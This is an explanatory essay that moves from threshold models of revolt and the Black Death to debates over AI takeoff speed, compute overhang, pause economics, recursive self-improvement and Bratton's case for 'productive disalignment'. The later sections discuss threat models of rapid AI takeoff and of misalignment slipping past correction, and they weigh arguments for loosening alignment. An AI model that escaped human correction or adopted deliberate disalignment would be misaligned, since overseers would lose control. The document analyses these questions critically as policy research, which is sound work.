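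The simplest version gives the two considerations equal weight. Let *S* be the share of the population that the person expects to support the opposition, and let *x*, between 0 and 1, be how close the person's private view is to the opposition's. Then backing the opposition is worth *S* + *x*, and backing the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person switches when

*S* > 1 − *x*

Someone at *x* = 0.9, who detests the government, joins the opposition once it includes a little more than 10% of the population, while someone at *x* = 0.3 waits until it passes 70%. This switching point is the person's threshold, a term the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used for riots. He defined it as the proportion of a group that a person must see join before joining too, and called people with a threshold of zero instigators.

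*Now out of Never* has an example with ten people, whose thresholds, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests regardless, which makes 10% of the population. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the protest stops at one.

Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad encounter with the police, and that person's threshold falls to 10. The one existing protester is 10% of the group, so this person joins and brings the total to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins and brings it to 30%, and so on up to the person with a threshold of 80. Nine people are now in the street. The tenth, whose threshold is 100, stays at home because the other nine make up only 90% of the group.

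The average threshold fell from 47 to 46, and turnout rose from 10% to 90%. Even an opinion poll that everyone answered honestly would barely have detected the change in thresholds. Conversely, if everyone between the first person and the last had a threshold of 20, the average would be only 26, yet only the first person would protest. A population can be much readier to revolt and still remain quiet, because a protest grows only if its current size is enough to bring in someone else.

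*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) shows the same thing with a second pair of ten-agent populations. Where the thresholds rise in even steps, the behaviour spreads to everyone in nine steps. Where they fall into two clusters, it stalls for good at five. (The exact rule matters as well. A classroom version of Kuran's model, the University of Rochester's *COU 4*, counts the joiner as part of the crowd. Under that rule the two people with thresholds of 20 would be indifferent about joining the first protester, and Kuran's original population might not stop at one.)

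Kuran's model explains why revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. Once the regime has fallen, people reveal complaints they used to hide, and some exaggerate how long they have held them. Historians then find plenty of reasons why the revolution had to happen. But this concealment and exaggeration also make the theory hard to test, because nobody can measure thresholds beforehand and people have good reasons to misreport them afterwards. Kuran also studied only revolutions that came as a surprise, so his cases can't show how often people in a quiet country are actually content.

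Later work suggests that hidden opposition can fade over time, and that uprisings elsewhere can discourage people from voicing it. *Authority matters* models people whose beliefs gradually adjust to their public behaviour, so that thresholds rise and the existing order becomes more stable. *Never out of Now* compared data from before and after the Arab Spring and found that the uprisings reduced open criticism of the regime in some authoritarian countries. Where people feared that something worse would replace the government, signs that it was weak gave them a reason to keep quiet.

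People can also have more than one reason to follow a crowd. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews a model by the political economist Susanne Lohmann, who applied it to the Leipzig protests that began in 1989. In her model, protesters reveal information about how many people want a different regime, and the existing regime collapses when enough of that information is public. A large crowd makes protest safer in Kuran's model, while in Lohmann's it also changes what people believe about the regime's support.

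Neither model determines what comes next. Kuran fixes the opposition's programme in advance and allows only two public positions. A person at *x* = 0.3, whose private view is closer to the government's, will therefore still join the opposition once it has more than 70% of the population. An opposition that large includes many people who do not share its leaders' aims. Kuran adds that revolutionary regimes turn to repression, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution, partly because their leaders remember how quickly their predecessors lost support.

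### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death suggests that a shock does not by itself determine the direction of reform. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, retell the comparison from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce everywhere. Workers' growing power weakened feudalism in the west, while in the east lords held pay down and serfdom grew stronger.

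Nagar and Eaves oversimplify when they write that western lords did not use their power in this way. The English parliament tried to hold wages at their old level in the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but largely failed because lords with empty fields had good reason to offer runaways better terms and ask few questions. By 1500, according to *The Black Death and the Great Transition* (2021), western peasants commonly held their land by copyhold, a legal right to occupy it for a fixed annual payment. Eastern lords responded to the same labour shortage by restricting their peasants' right to move, taking more of their land and demanding more unpaid labour, as Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East* describes.

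Economists have argued that a labour shortage can either strengthen or weaken coercion. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) traces the first argument to Evsey Domar, who in 1970 blamed the plague's death toll for the later growth of serfdom in the east. When workers are scarce, each is worth more to a lord, who therefore gains more by forcing them to stay. In 1976 Robert Brenner objected that the west had lost a comparable share of its people, yet coercion there had declined. In a later model by Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, scarcity raises the value of a captive worker but also improves the offers that worker can find elsewhere, which makes captivity harder to enforce. Which effect prevails depends on whether lords can close off the alternatives, such as towns that take in runaways or neighbours who hire them.

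Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, offers an explanation for why eastern lords could close them off. She argues that serfdom was against the interests of kings and princes, who gave way where they depended on the nobility to pay for war. Using data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century, she finds that lords imposed serfdom in areas where rulers had few other resources for war or defence. On this account, Polish peasants lost their freedom partly because of the state of the royal treasury, which had nothing to do with the plague.

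Other regional differences complicate the comparison. The two regions may not have suffered equally, since the population crash hit the more urbanised west disproportionately, according to *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)*. Western serfdom was already eroding in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, so the plague may have sped up its decline. In the east, serfdom tightened much more slowly, so other causes, such as growing grain exports, had time to intervene.

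These objections weaken the claim that the plague caused the divergence, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that a shock doesn't determine the direction of reform. A milder plague in the east could explain why serfdom loosened less there, but not easily why it tightened. The direction depended on who could enforce their preferred response, which depended largely on institutions and alliances that existed before the shock or independently of it.

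The deliberate claim is that people should open or widen a gap to bring about reform. Its defenders have the difficult task of showing that the people who will be strong when the pressure is released also want that reform. It is not enough to show that the old rules are bad or that many people privately hate them.

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another such shock, and they think institutions in different countries will diverge more the faster its capabilities grow and the more concentrated they are. But the plague made labour scarce, which gave peasants in both regions bargaining power, even though eastern lords managed to take it away. AI that replaces workers makes labour less scarce, so workers could have less bargaining power from the start.

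## Overhang in the debate over takeoff speed, 2008 to 2026

The speed of AI progress limits how long workers and governments have to respond. People were debating that speed long before AI could do much. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in a series of blog posts that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that many firms would share and trade their improvements, so no single project was likely to get far ahead. People soon cited compute overhang as a reason why one advance in software might have an outsized effect.

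### Why a software bottleneck could end in a jump

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) started from a forecast that several well-known AI researchers had made in some form. In this forecast, computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and somebody would write software to match within about two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the software step, because someone can own a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

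If the critics are right, AI will arrive later, but perhaps more abruptly. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) compares two cases. In the first, hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine large enough to run it, so the AI takes up nearly the whole machine. That leaves little capacity for a second copy, and further progress has to wait for more chips.

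In the other case, software is the bottleneck. Chips keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find them, the available hardware is far better than one human-level AI needs, so they can immediately run many copies or a much faster version. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, noting that software runs faster on a faster computer while a brain runs at a fixed rate. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after hardware could first run it, the money that would once have run one human-level AI will run about a thousand.

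Sandberg thought there was decent evidence for the software bottleneck. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected the research was largely serial. Researchers must see the result of one experiment before designing the next, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

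Sandberg concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect a late and very sharp takeoff, for which most societies would be unprepared. This differs from Ogburn's cultural lag, in which machines are already injuring people but the law has not changed. After decades of disappointing results, people would believe there was nothing to prepare for, and Sandberg saw little incentive to maintain expensive protections against an event that looked unlikely.

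Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discussed the overhang as part of a wider case for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs better AI. They declined to assume that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would continue. The argument requires only a period in which hardware got ahead of software. *Computing overhang*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this might happen sooner than comparisons with the brain imply, because natural selection shaped human thinking for ancestral problems. Engineers are free to reach general intelligence another way, possibly with less computing.

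The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its widest audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of improvement as optimization power (the effort and skill that go into making a system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve further). A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because developers can improve the system a great deal just by running it on computers that already exist.

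Modern AI makes the hardware-limited case less gentle than Sandberg expected, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. A common rule of thumb is that a language model needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) during training, and about two when it runs. A cluster that spends 100 days training a model on 10 trillion tokens could then, at the same efficiency, produce about 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough for roughly 350,000 copies that each write ten tokens a second without a break. Real systems fall well short of this because they use chips less efficiently when they generate text. Still, a developer who needed every available chip to train the first human-level AI could run a great many copies as soon as training ended.

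### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the four-year test

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff does not depend on idle chips. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the main issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking people or machines gain by investing thought and computing power in building better minds. If the returns stay high, each improved system helps produce the next one and progress keeps accelerating.

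Yudkowsky draws heavily on human evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is built on nearly the same plan as a human's, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. A fairly small change in brain design brought a very large change in what the animal could do. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, and that people might get little warning from the system just below it.

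In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that AI may eventually improve explosively, but he expects slightly less powerful systems to transform the economy and the balance of military power before then. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it earlier. He thinks the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans is a misleading guide to AI progress because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI companies do select for usefulness, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

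A "slow" takeoff can therefore mean that AI has large effects sooner. Christiano expects powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a lot, whereas Yudkowsky thinks life may look fairly normal until shortly before the end.

Christiano proposed a way to make the disagreement measurable. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The longer wording quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at around 3%, which doubles output in about 23 years, so even the slow scenario requires growth far beyond recent experience.

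A takeoff can fail the test without any sudden break in growth. If growth starts at 3% and doubles each year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%, output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 48% year. This happens before any one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead quadruples each year from 3%, to 12%, 48% and 192%, output rises by at most about three-quarters in the four years before the 192% year, so the takeoff counts as fast.

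*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related objection that AI may start as such a small part of the economy that even steady technical progress barely affects total output until AI is close to transforming everything. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly to treating growth figures as a proxy for AI progress.

The test measures absorption as well as capability. Output cannot double because of AI unless firms deploy it, customers buy what it makes and regulators let them. Yudkowsky relies on this when he predicts that the economy will stay on trend. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would add little to output if trials and approval still took most of a year. If institutions block or neglect a rapidly improving technology for long enough, a large civilizational overhang builds up while growth figures stay steady,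 and any later surge is more likely to count as fast by this test. A government that waited for those figures to show a takeoff could miss the rise in capability, because its own slowness would be holding growth down.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how preparation should differ under each view. If takeoff is fast, whoever builds the first transformative AI may control the whole process, so technical details matter most and there may be no time to lobby anybody. If it is slow, many technologies arrive through the usual political and commercial channels, so people should get better at steering governments and companies. The article also reports Yudkowsky's reply that progress may look smooth in hindsight, to someone who knows which measure to plot, and still surprise the people living through it.

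### Altman's argument for starting sooner

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the overhang to defend rapid development. In his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans) would let people and institutions understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI would release successively stronger systems so that society could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low.

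Altman thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. He wrote that starting early would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Commenters debate this passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. One explains that if everyone stopped working on AI for ten years, chips might improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop could run an AGI. If researchers keep using the best available chips, that unused computing power never builds up.

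*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument more fully, though its two writers did not entirely accept it. They concede that a late start would be better if the takeoff were sure to be just as slow, since people would have more time before the takeoff and the same amount during it. The case for hurrying is that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of laboratories, all of them Western, worked at the frontier, and most took the risks seriously, but these conditions might not last.

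The reconstructed argument also rests on the premise that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. During the takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and regulators, who usually respond to events, have events to respond to. Collingridge's dilemma supports this premise, because some effects of a technology appear only after people use it.

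One objection is that the argument treats two kinds of spare computing power as one. In 2023 developers could still have spent far more on training than they were spending. If transformative AI had arrived then, they could have scaled it up very quickly just by spending more, and one commenter on Altman's essay considered this plainly a large overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches a similar result with a model in which, if investment has not reached its maximum when takeoff starts, raising investment early makes the takeoff significantly faster. The largest overhang in that model is unexploited software efficiency, which buying up today's chips does nothing to prevent.

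Other critics doubted that Altman was following his own argument. By early 2024 he was seeking money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the stock of computing power. Others thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had intensified the race among companies, bringing AGI closer and making coordination harder. The argument could still be right even if Altman didn't follow it, but these actions suggest that concern about overhang was not the main reason for OpenAI's decisions.

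A commenter on the reconstruction added that a company can choose how quickly to proceed but can't choose a slow takeoff, since the technology largely determines what follows. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that by 2025 OpenAI expected AGI to come through steady, incremental progress rather than one dramatic breakthrough. If that is right, moving quickly is less necessary as a safeguard against a sudden breakthrough, though a long moratorium could still create an overhang.

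### Few precedents for a jump after a pause

If pauses tend to end in jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for them in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 entries on technological progress and from 21 case studies. It sought technologies that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving, and that then caught up quickly.

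The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car took the record that year, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to the old trend, and then stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, and somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if it had mattered more.

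Fibre-optic cables showed a clearer pause and leap back to trend, but the pause came from the technology itself. The next generation needed three changes to work at the same time, where earlier generations had mostly needed one. That resembles Sandberg's software bottleneck more than a ban. Alcohol in the United States looked like a promising example because Congress and the states banned it in 1920 and legalised it again in 1933, while industry went on improving. But Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. A discussion of the findings in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* adds the American navy between the wars as a possible partial case, though navies grow mainly in response to other navies.

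AI Impacts offers several reasons why jumps might be rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent restrictions, as happened with research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Investors leave a field when it looks blocked, and trained people leave more slowly. The input may also stop improving. Makers of jet engines did not need racing drivers as customers, but AI accounts for a large share of the world's purchases of graphics chips and nearly all purchases of more specialised ones, so a ban on AI would remove much of the reason to develop better chips.

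This is good evidence against treating a jump as the default. It is weaker evidence that a jump can't happen, because very few technologies have had a long pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving, so the pattern had few chances to appear. The point about demand also depends on what a government bans. If it bans only training stronger models, companies can still sell access to existing ones and will still want chips to run them.

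### A two-year pause in numbers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, lists estimates of how fast the inputs to AI progress grow in normal times. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, which is equivalent to tripling the computing power. Effective compute combines the two, so at 5x and 3x a year it grows roughly 15x in one year and 225x in two.

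Suppose governments ban all training of more capable models for two years and then lift the ban completely. The growth rates below for that period are illustrative assumptions.

| Scenario | Hardware growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Growth in two years | Equivalent normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5x | 3x | 225x | 24 months |
| Pause, inputs keep improving | 2.5x | 3x | about 56x | about 18 months |
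| Pause, inputs slow down | 1.4x | 1.5x | about 4x | about 7 months |

Even in the first pause, hardware grows more slowly than 5x because developers are no longer raising their budgets for each new training run. When that pause ends, they can use about 56 times as much effective compute as before. This gain would normally take 18 months, so the two-year pause delays AI by only about six months, and the other 18 months of progress come in a sudden jump. In the other pause, where investors and researchers have left the field, the jump is about 4x and the delay is about 17 months.

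"At once" exaggerates slightly, since a large training run takes months. The calculation also multiplies hardware and algorithmic gains as if they were independent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that they are not, because recent algorithmic progress has mostly helped at large scale. In an extreme version of their model, capability stops rising unless training compute grows, however much algorithms improve. Researchers confined to small models would also have less reason to look for methods that help only very large ones, and little chance to test them, so 3x a year is a generous assumption for a pause.

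Institutions gain two years to catch up while AI stands still. Courts can hear cases about systems that already exist, schools can redesign their exams, and agencies can hire people who understand the models. But institutions also risk facing 18 months of progress all at once when the pause ends. They might still benefit overall if they began the pause badly behind. They would do worse if they spent the two years assuming that the next generation of AI would resemble the current one.

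One commenter on the reconstruction of Altman's argument guesses that a pause would gain six months at the present level of AI and lose three months at a more advanced level. The pause would then be worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two present ones. Another commenter thinks that, for safety research, time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time beforehand, which would make the pause a net loss for researchers. A legislature that has not yet dealt with existing models might value the months differently, so the same pause can help one institution and hurt another.

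A government could also lift the limit gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Altman himself suggests in his essay that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit how fast their computing grows. But the unused stock remains during a gradual release. A company that cheats gains much more when the overhang is 56x than when it is 4x, so a larger stock requires better enforcement.

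### What governments did with the warning about COVID-19

The hope behind a slow takeoff is that people will see smaller problems first and learn from them. COVID-19 was a hard test of that hope, because governments had already seen dangerous coronaviruses. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and a 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea infected 186 people and killed 38. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for preparedness.

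South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases of COVID-19 at almost the same time, in January 2020. South Korea had changed its law after MERS so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first commercial test on 4 February. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits early that month, and regulators did not give other laboratories more freedom to use their own tests until 29 February. For most of that month, American officials did not know how far the virus had spread.

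Everyone could have learned from MERS, but it was mainly the country that had suffered a bad outbreak that rewrote its rules. People seem to learn from such warnings only when they are harmed themselves, and even then only if somebody turns the lesson into a law or a budget while the memory is fresh. A serious AI accident in one country might therefore do little to prepare others.

Vaccines are the best counterexample. Scientists had already learned from work on the MERS virus how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, eleven months later, which was far quicker than usual. Here an earlier outbreak did lead to learning, largely because a small group of researchers had kept working on the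 problem in the years between.

Yudkowsky took a bleaker lesson from the same events. He noted that even after the vaccines had worked, rich countries did not scramble to build many more factories for everyone else. A defender of slow takeoff can answer that governments do sometimes notice that a policy is failing and change it, as the Americans eventually did with testing. In early 2020 cases could double within days, so a lot of harm could occur before a policy changed. If a slow takeoff gives governments years instead of weeks, they will have more opportunities to correct themselves.

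In other respects AI could be the harder case. AI companies have customers and investors who want progress to continue, while nobody earned revenue by selling the virus. Most people agreed fairly soon on what a death from COVID-19 was, but they already disagree about which of AI's effects count as harm. Even though nearly all members of the World Health Organization acknowledged the danger of pandemics, they took more than five years from the start of the emergency to adopt an agreement on future ones. The agreement, adopted in May 2025, left the rules on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines for later negotiation.

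### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

A long takeoff could still speed up at the end if AI accelerates the research that improves it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become self-sustaining, with AI progress continuing to accelerate even if developers added no more researchers or chips. Fully automating the research would not be enough by itself, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

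Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have improved roughly threefold a year while research inputs have grown at about the same rate. They estimate the last factor at about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

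To see how close AI companies are to this, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The economists think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them and coding is only part of research.

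The margin is narrow, though. The same paper lists one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure in the formula and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If the true productivity gain is only twofold, which is the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, the gain per point falls to about 4% and the feedback is too weak again. The result therefore depends on two numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well. The authors also think the return to better AI has been rising lately.

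Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues more confidently that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but it concerns a future in which AI does the research itself. Both could be right if feedback overcomes diminishing returns only once AI replaces engineers instead of helping them.

The feedback might also run out after a short burst of progress. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Progress may also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly at tasks whose answers are quick to check, such as mathematics and software, and much more slowly at work where nobody can easily tell whether an answer was good.

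Uneven progress of this kind would strain some institutions much more than others. Mathematical journals and software security teams might face a flood of new results while hospitals noticed little change. A regulator that watched average progress would miss the strain on the journals and security teams. A small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries. Developers would also have less time to find and correct technical misalignment before the next system arrived.

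The speed matters because the institutions that must respond still work at a human pace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written with the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers a century of technological progress within a few years, with many decisions that would be hard to reverse. If that progress took five years, a law that needed two years to pass would come into force after forty years' worth of new technology.

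People outside the laboratories can also slow the process. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues note, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through over three years. Town councils may refuse building permits for reasons unrelated to recursive self-improvement, but if AI progress still needs ever more computing power, enough refusals would slow it. They would do much less to slow gains from better software on existing chips.

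## The case for a useful mismatch between AI and society, from 2023

Society can narrow the gap between what AI can do and what institutions can absorb by slowing AI or by changing the institutions. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton argues for changing the institutions, and he thinks part of the gap is worth having. He made his case in June 2023 at Central Saint Martins, an art college in London, three months after an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bratton dismissed the letter, saying that no pause button existed and that nobody was in charge of AI as a whole, so the signatories had no one to petition.

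### Bratton's argument in five steps

Bratton (2023), in *After Alignment*, moves between astronomy, neuroscience and design without numbering his claims. In order, they are roughly these:

1. AI is not only a reflection of human culture.
2. Some technologies change what people can know, as telescopes did, as well as what they can do.
3. AI is a technology of this kind.
4. AI will therefore discover things that people have trouble understanding or accepting. These epistemic overhangs are "not pathologies" but a large part of AI's value.
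5. Culture must therefore adapt to what AI reveals, just as AI must adapt to culture.

Bratton opens by attacking what he calls reflectionism, the belief that AI is or should be an image of humanity. He finds it in popular writing on AI ethics, where the complaint is that AI copies the prejudices of the society that built it, and in popular writing on alignment, where the complaint is that AI lacks human values and developers must supply them. He concedes that this is a caricature and that serious researchers do better. He thinks both complaints can hold only if alignment runs in both directions.

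I don't think that follows. A child can pick up its parents' prejudices without their caution. A hiring program can copy an employer's past discrimination and also exploit a scoring error that no human recruiter would have thought of. AI can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in another without culture having to adapt.

Other parts of the lecture better support the claim that AI is more than a reflection. Biotechnology researchers use language models to predict gene sequences, and the patterns in genes come from evolution, regardless of what people believe about them. Bratton also mentions research on how AI systems detect edges in images, which led scientists towards a similar mechanism in the brain. He gives no details, so this example is hard to assess.

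Bratton draws on the Polish writer Stanisław Lem for the idea that some technologies change what people can know. A bulldozer matters mainly because it moves earth, but the telescope also changed people's beliefs about where they live. Bratton's modern example is climate change, which nobody could have established without satellites, ocean sensors and supercomputer simulations. *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation* (Bratton, 2025) describes a loop in which people design an instrument according to their current picture of the world and then learn from it that the picture is wrong. Bratton calls the resulting shock a Copernican trauma, after Sigmund Freud's remarks on discoveries that hurt human pride.

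The argument depends most on its least defended claim, that AI belongs in the same category as telescopes. A telescope gathers light from an object that exists, but a language model can produce a confident sentence about a planet whether or not the planet exists.

### A strange move and a long strike

The game of Go offers an example of an epistemic overhang. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game looked wrong to many experts, but AlphaGo won that game. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unconventional 78th move. A 2025 article in Antikythera's journal treats the two moves as a case of human and machine minds adapting to each other.

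Other players adapted too. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved significantly after programs stronger than any human appeared, and they tried more new moves. This is a successful example of something close to what Bratton means by culture adapting to AI.

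An application overhang arises when society has trouble integrating something AI can do, and Hollywood had one in 2023. In a July 2024 lecture on Antikythera's website, Bratton contrasts the hallucinated dog faces that image software produced in 2015 with the actors' and writers' strikes less than a decade later. By then, software could draft a script or imitate a performer, and existing contracts barely covered either. Writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118. AI was one of their grievances, along with streaming pay. Under the new agreements, studios can't require a writer to use AI, and they need an actor's consent before creating a digital replica.

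The strikes support the weak claim that a gap can sometimes prompt reform. They also cost film crews, who were not on strike, months of wages. The gap alone didn't produce the new rules. Writers and actors also had unions that could stop production. Freelance illustrators faced similar software but had no comparable way to make anyone negotiate.

### A discovery can be unsettling and false

The telescope, Bratton's favourite instrument, has also misled people. In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of lines on Mars, most of which were illusions. The American astronomer Percival Lowell later argued that they were canals, dug by intelligent beings to bring water from the poles. If he had been right, the discovery would have displaced humanity as thoroughly as Copernicus did. Photographs from the Mariner 4 spacecraft in 1965 showed craters and no canals.

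AI can mislead in a similar way. In 2017 the Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network, given photographs of a gay man and a heterosexual man, could tell which was which 81% of the time. They took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that much of the result could come from glasses, facial hair, make-up and the angle at which people hold a camera. If they were right, the network had mostly detected cultural habits of self-presentation, which Wang and Kosinski mistook for biology. Agüera y Arcas has since become one of Bratton's closest collaborators.

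The step from "AI will discover things that people have trouble accepting" to "culture must adapt" has a serious problem. People also have trouble accepting things that are wrong, and the shock feels much the same.

Bratton's best reply is already in one of his examples. *Everything's Computer!*, his introduction to the Antikythera programme, recalls that physicists described black holes mathematically and simulated them long before anyone saw one. A worldwide network of telescopes later produced an image that matched their predictions. On this model, people should check a surprising AI result against the evidence. They shouldn't dismiss it as a malfunction, or train the system to stop producing it, merely because it conflicts with what they believe.

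That position is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. Culture has to adapt only to findings that pass a check, and some fields have much better checks than others. A game of Go ends with a score, and the Lean organisations could certify the Riemann proof in a day because a computer can verify each step. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI's claims about how families or governments work, which would be the hardest claims for culture to adapt to.

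### Alignment as a tactic and as a long-term goal

At the end of the first part of the 2023 lecture, which Antikythera has published in full, Bratton separates alignment with a small *a* from Alignment with a capital. He accepts the first, a working tactic that makes a system do what its users intend, but rejects the second, the belief that human values as they stand should guide the development of machine intelligence over the long term. In his 2025 talk, he says he sees no problem with expecting an AI to carry out a request and refuse to make chemical weapons.

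He calls the danger "alignment overfitting". In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it performs badly on new ones. Similarly, an AI that fits present-day values too closely would serve people badly once conditions or moral opinions changed. For example, an AI trained on respectable opinion in 1850 would have advised women not to expect the vote.

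His slot machine example is less convincing. He describes the machine as perhaps the peak of human-centred design because it does exactly what the human wants, but it does what the casino wants. The player wants to win, or on reflection to go home with some money left, and the machine exploits an impulse that defeats both wishes. Korinek and Balwit would call this conflict between one party's goals and another's welfare a failure of social alignment. More attention to the player's values would help.

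Alignment researchers can also object that they never proposed freezing today's values. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. This leaves plenty of room for moral change. But nobody knows how to compute it, and companies instead train chatbots on ratings from present-day people. Bratton's criticism therefore applies better to common practice than to the more ambitious theories.

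The short term is also hard to separate from the long term. Antikythera's *Diffusion*, an undated announcement of a new venture, warns that choices made now will become self-reinforcing. If so, a tactic that everyone accepts for today's models may determine the character of later ones, especially when developers use today's models to help train them. Bratton could take this as a reason to loosen alignment now, while someone more worried about accidents could take it as a reason to get alignment right first, since an early mistake would be just as hard to undo.

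### What Bratton means by productive disalignment

The 2023 lecture contains neither "civilizational overhang" nor "productive misalignment". The closest match to the pair is "Civilizational overhang and productive disalignment", which heads a list of eight research briefs in the call for applicants to Antikythera's 2024 research studio, *Cognitive infrastructures*. Bratton usually prefers "disalignment", but his introduction to the programme uses "productive misalignment", along with "civilization-scale computational overhang".

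He also uses "productive disalignment" to mean more than a poor fit that leads to reform. The introduction defines it as dragging society towards the fundamental insights of AI, and the 2025 journal article applies it to machines that think differently from people. The benefit might equally be a better law, a new idea in biology or a stranger kind of picture.

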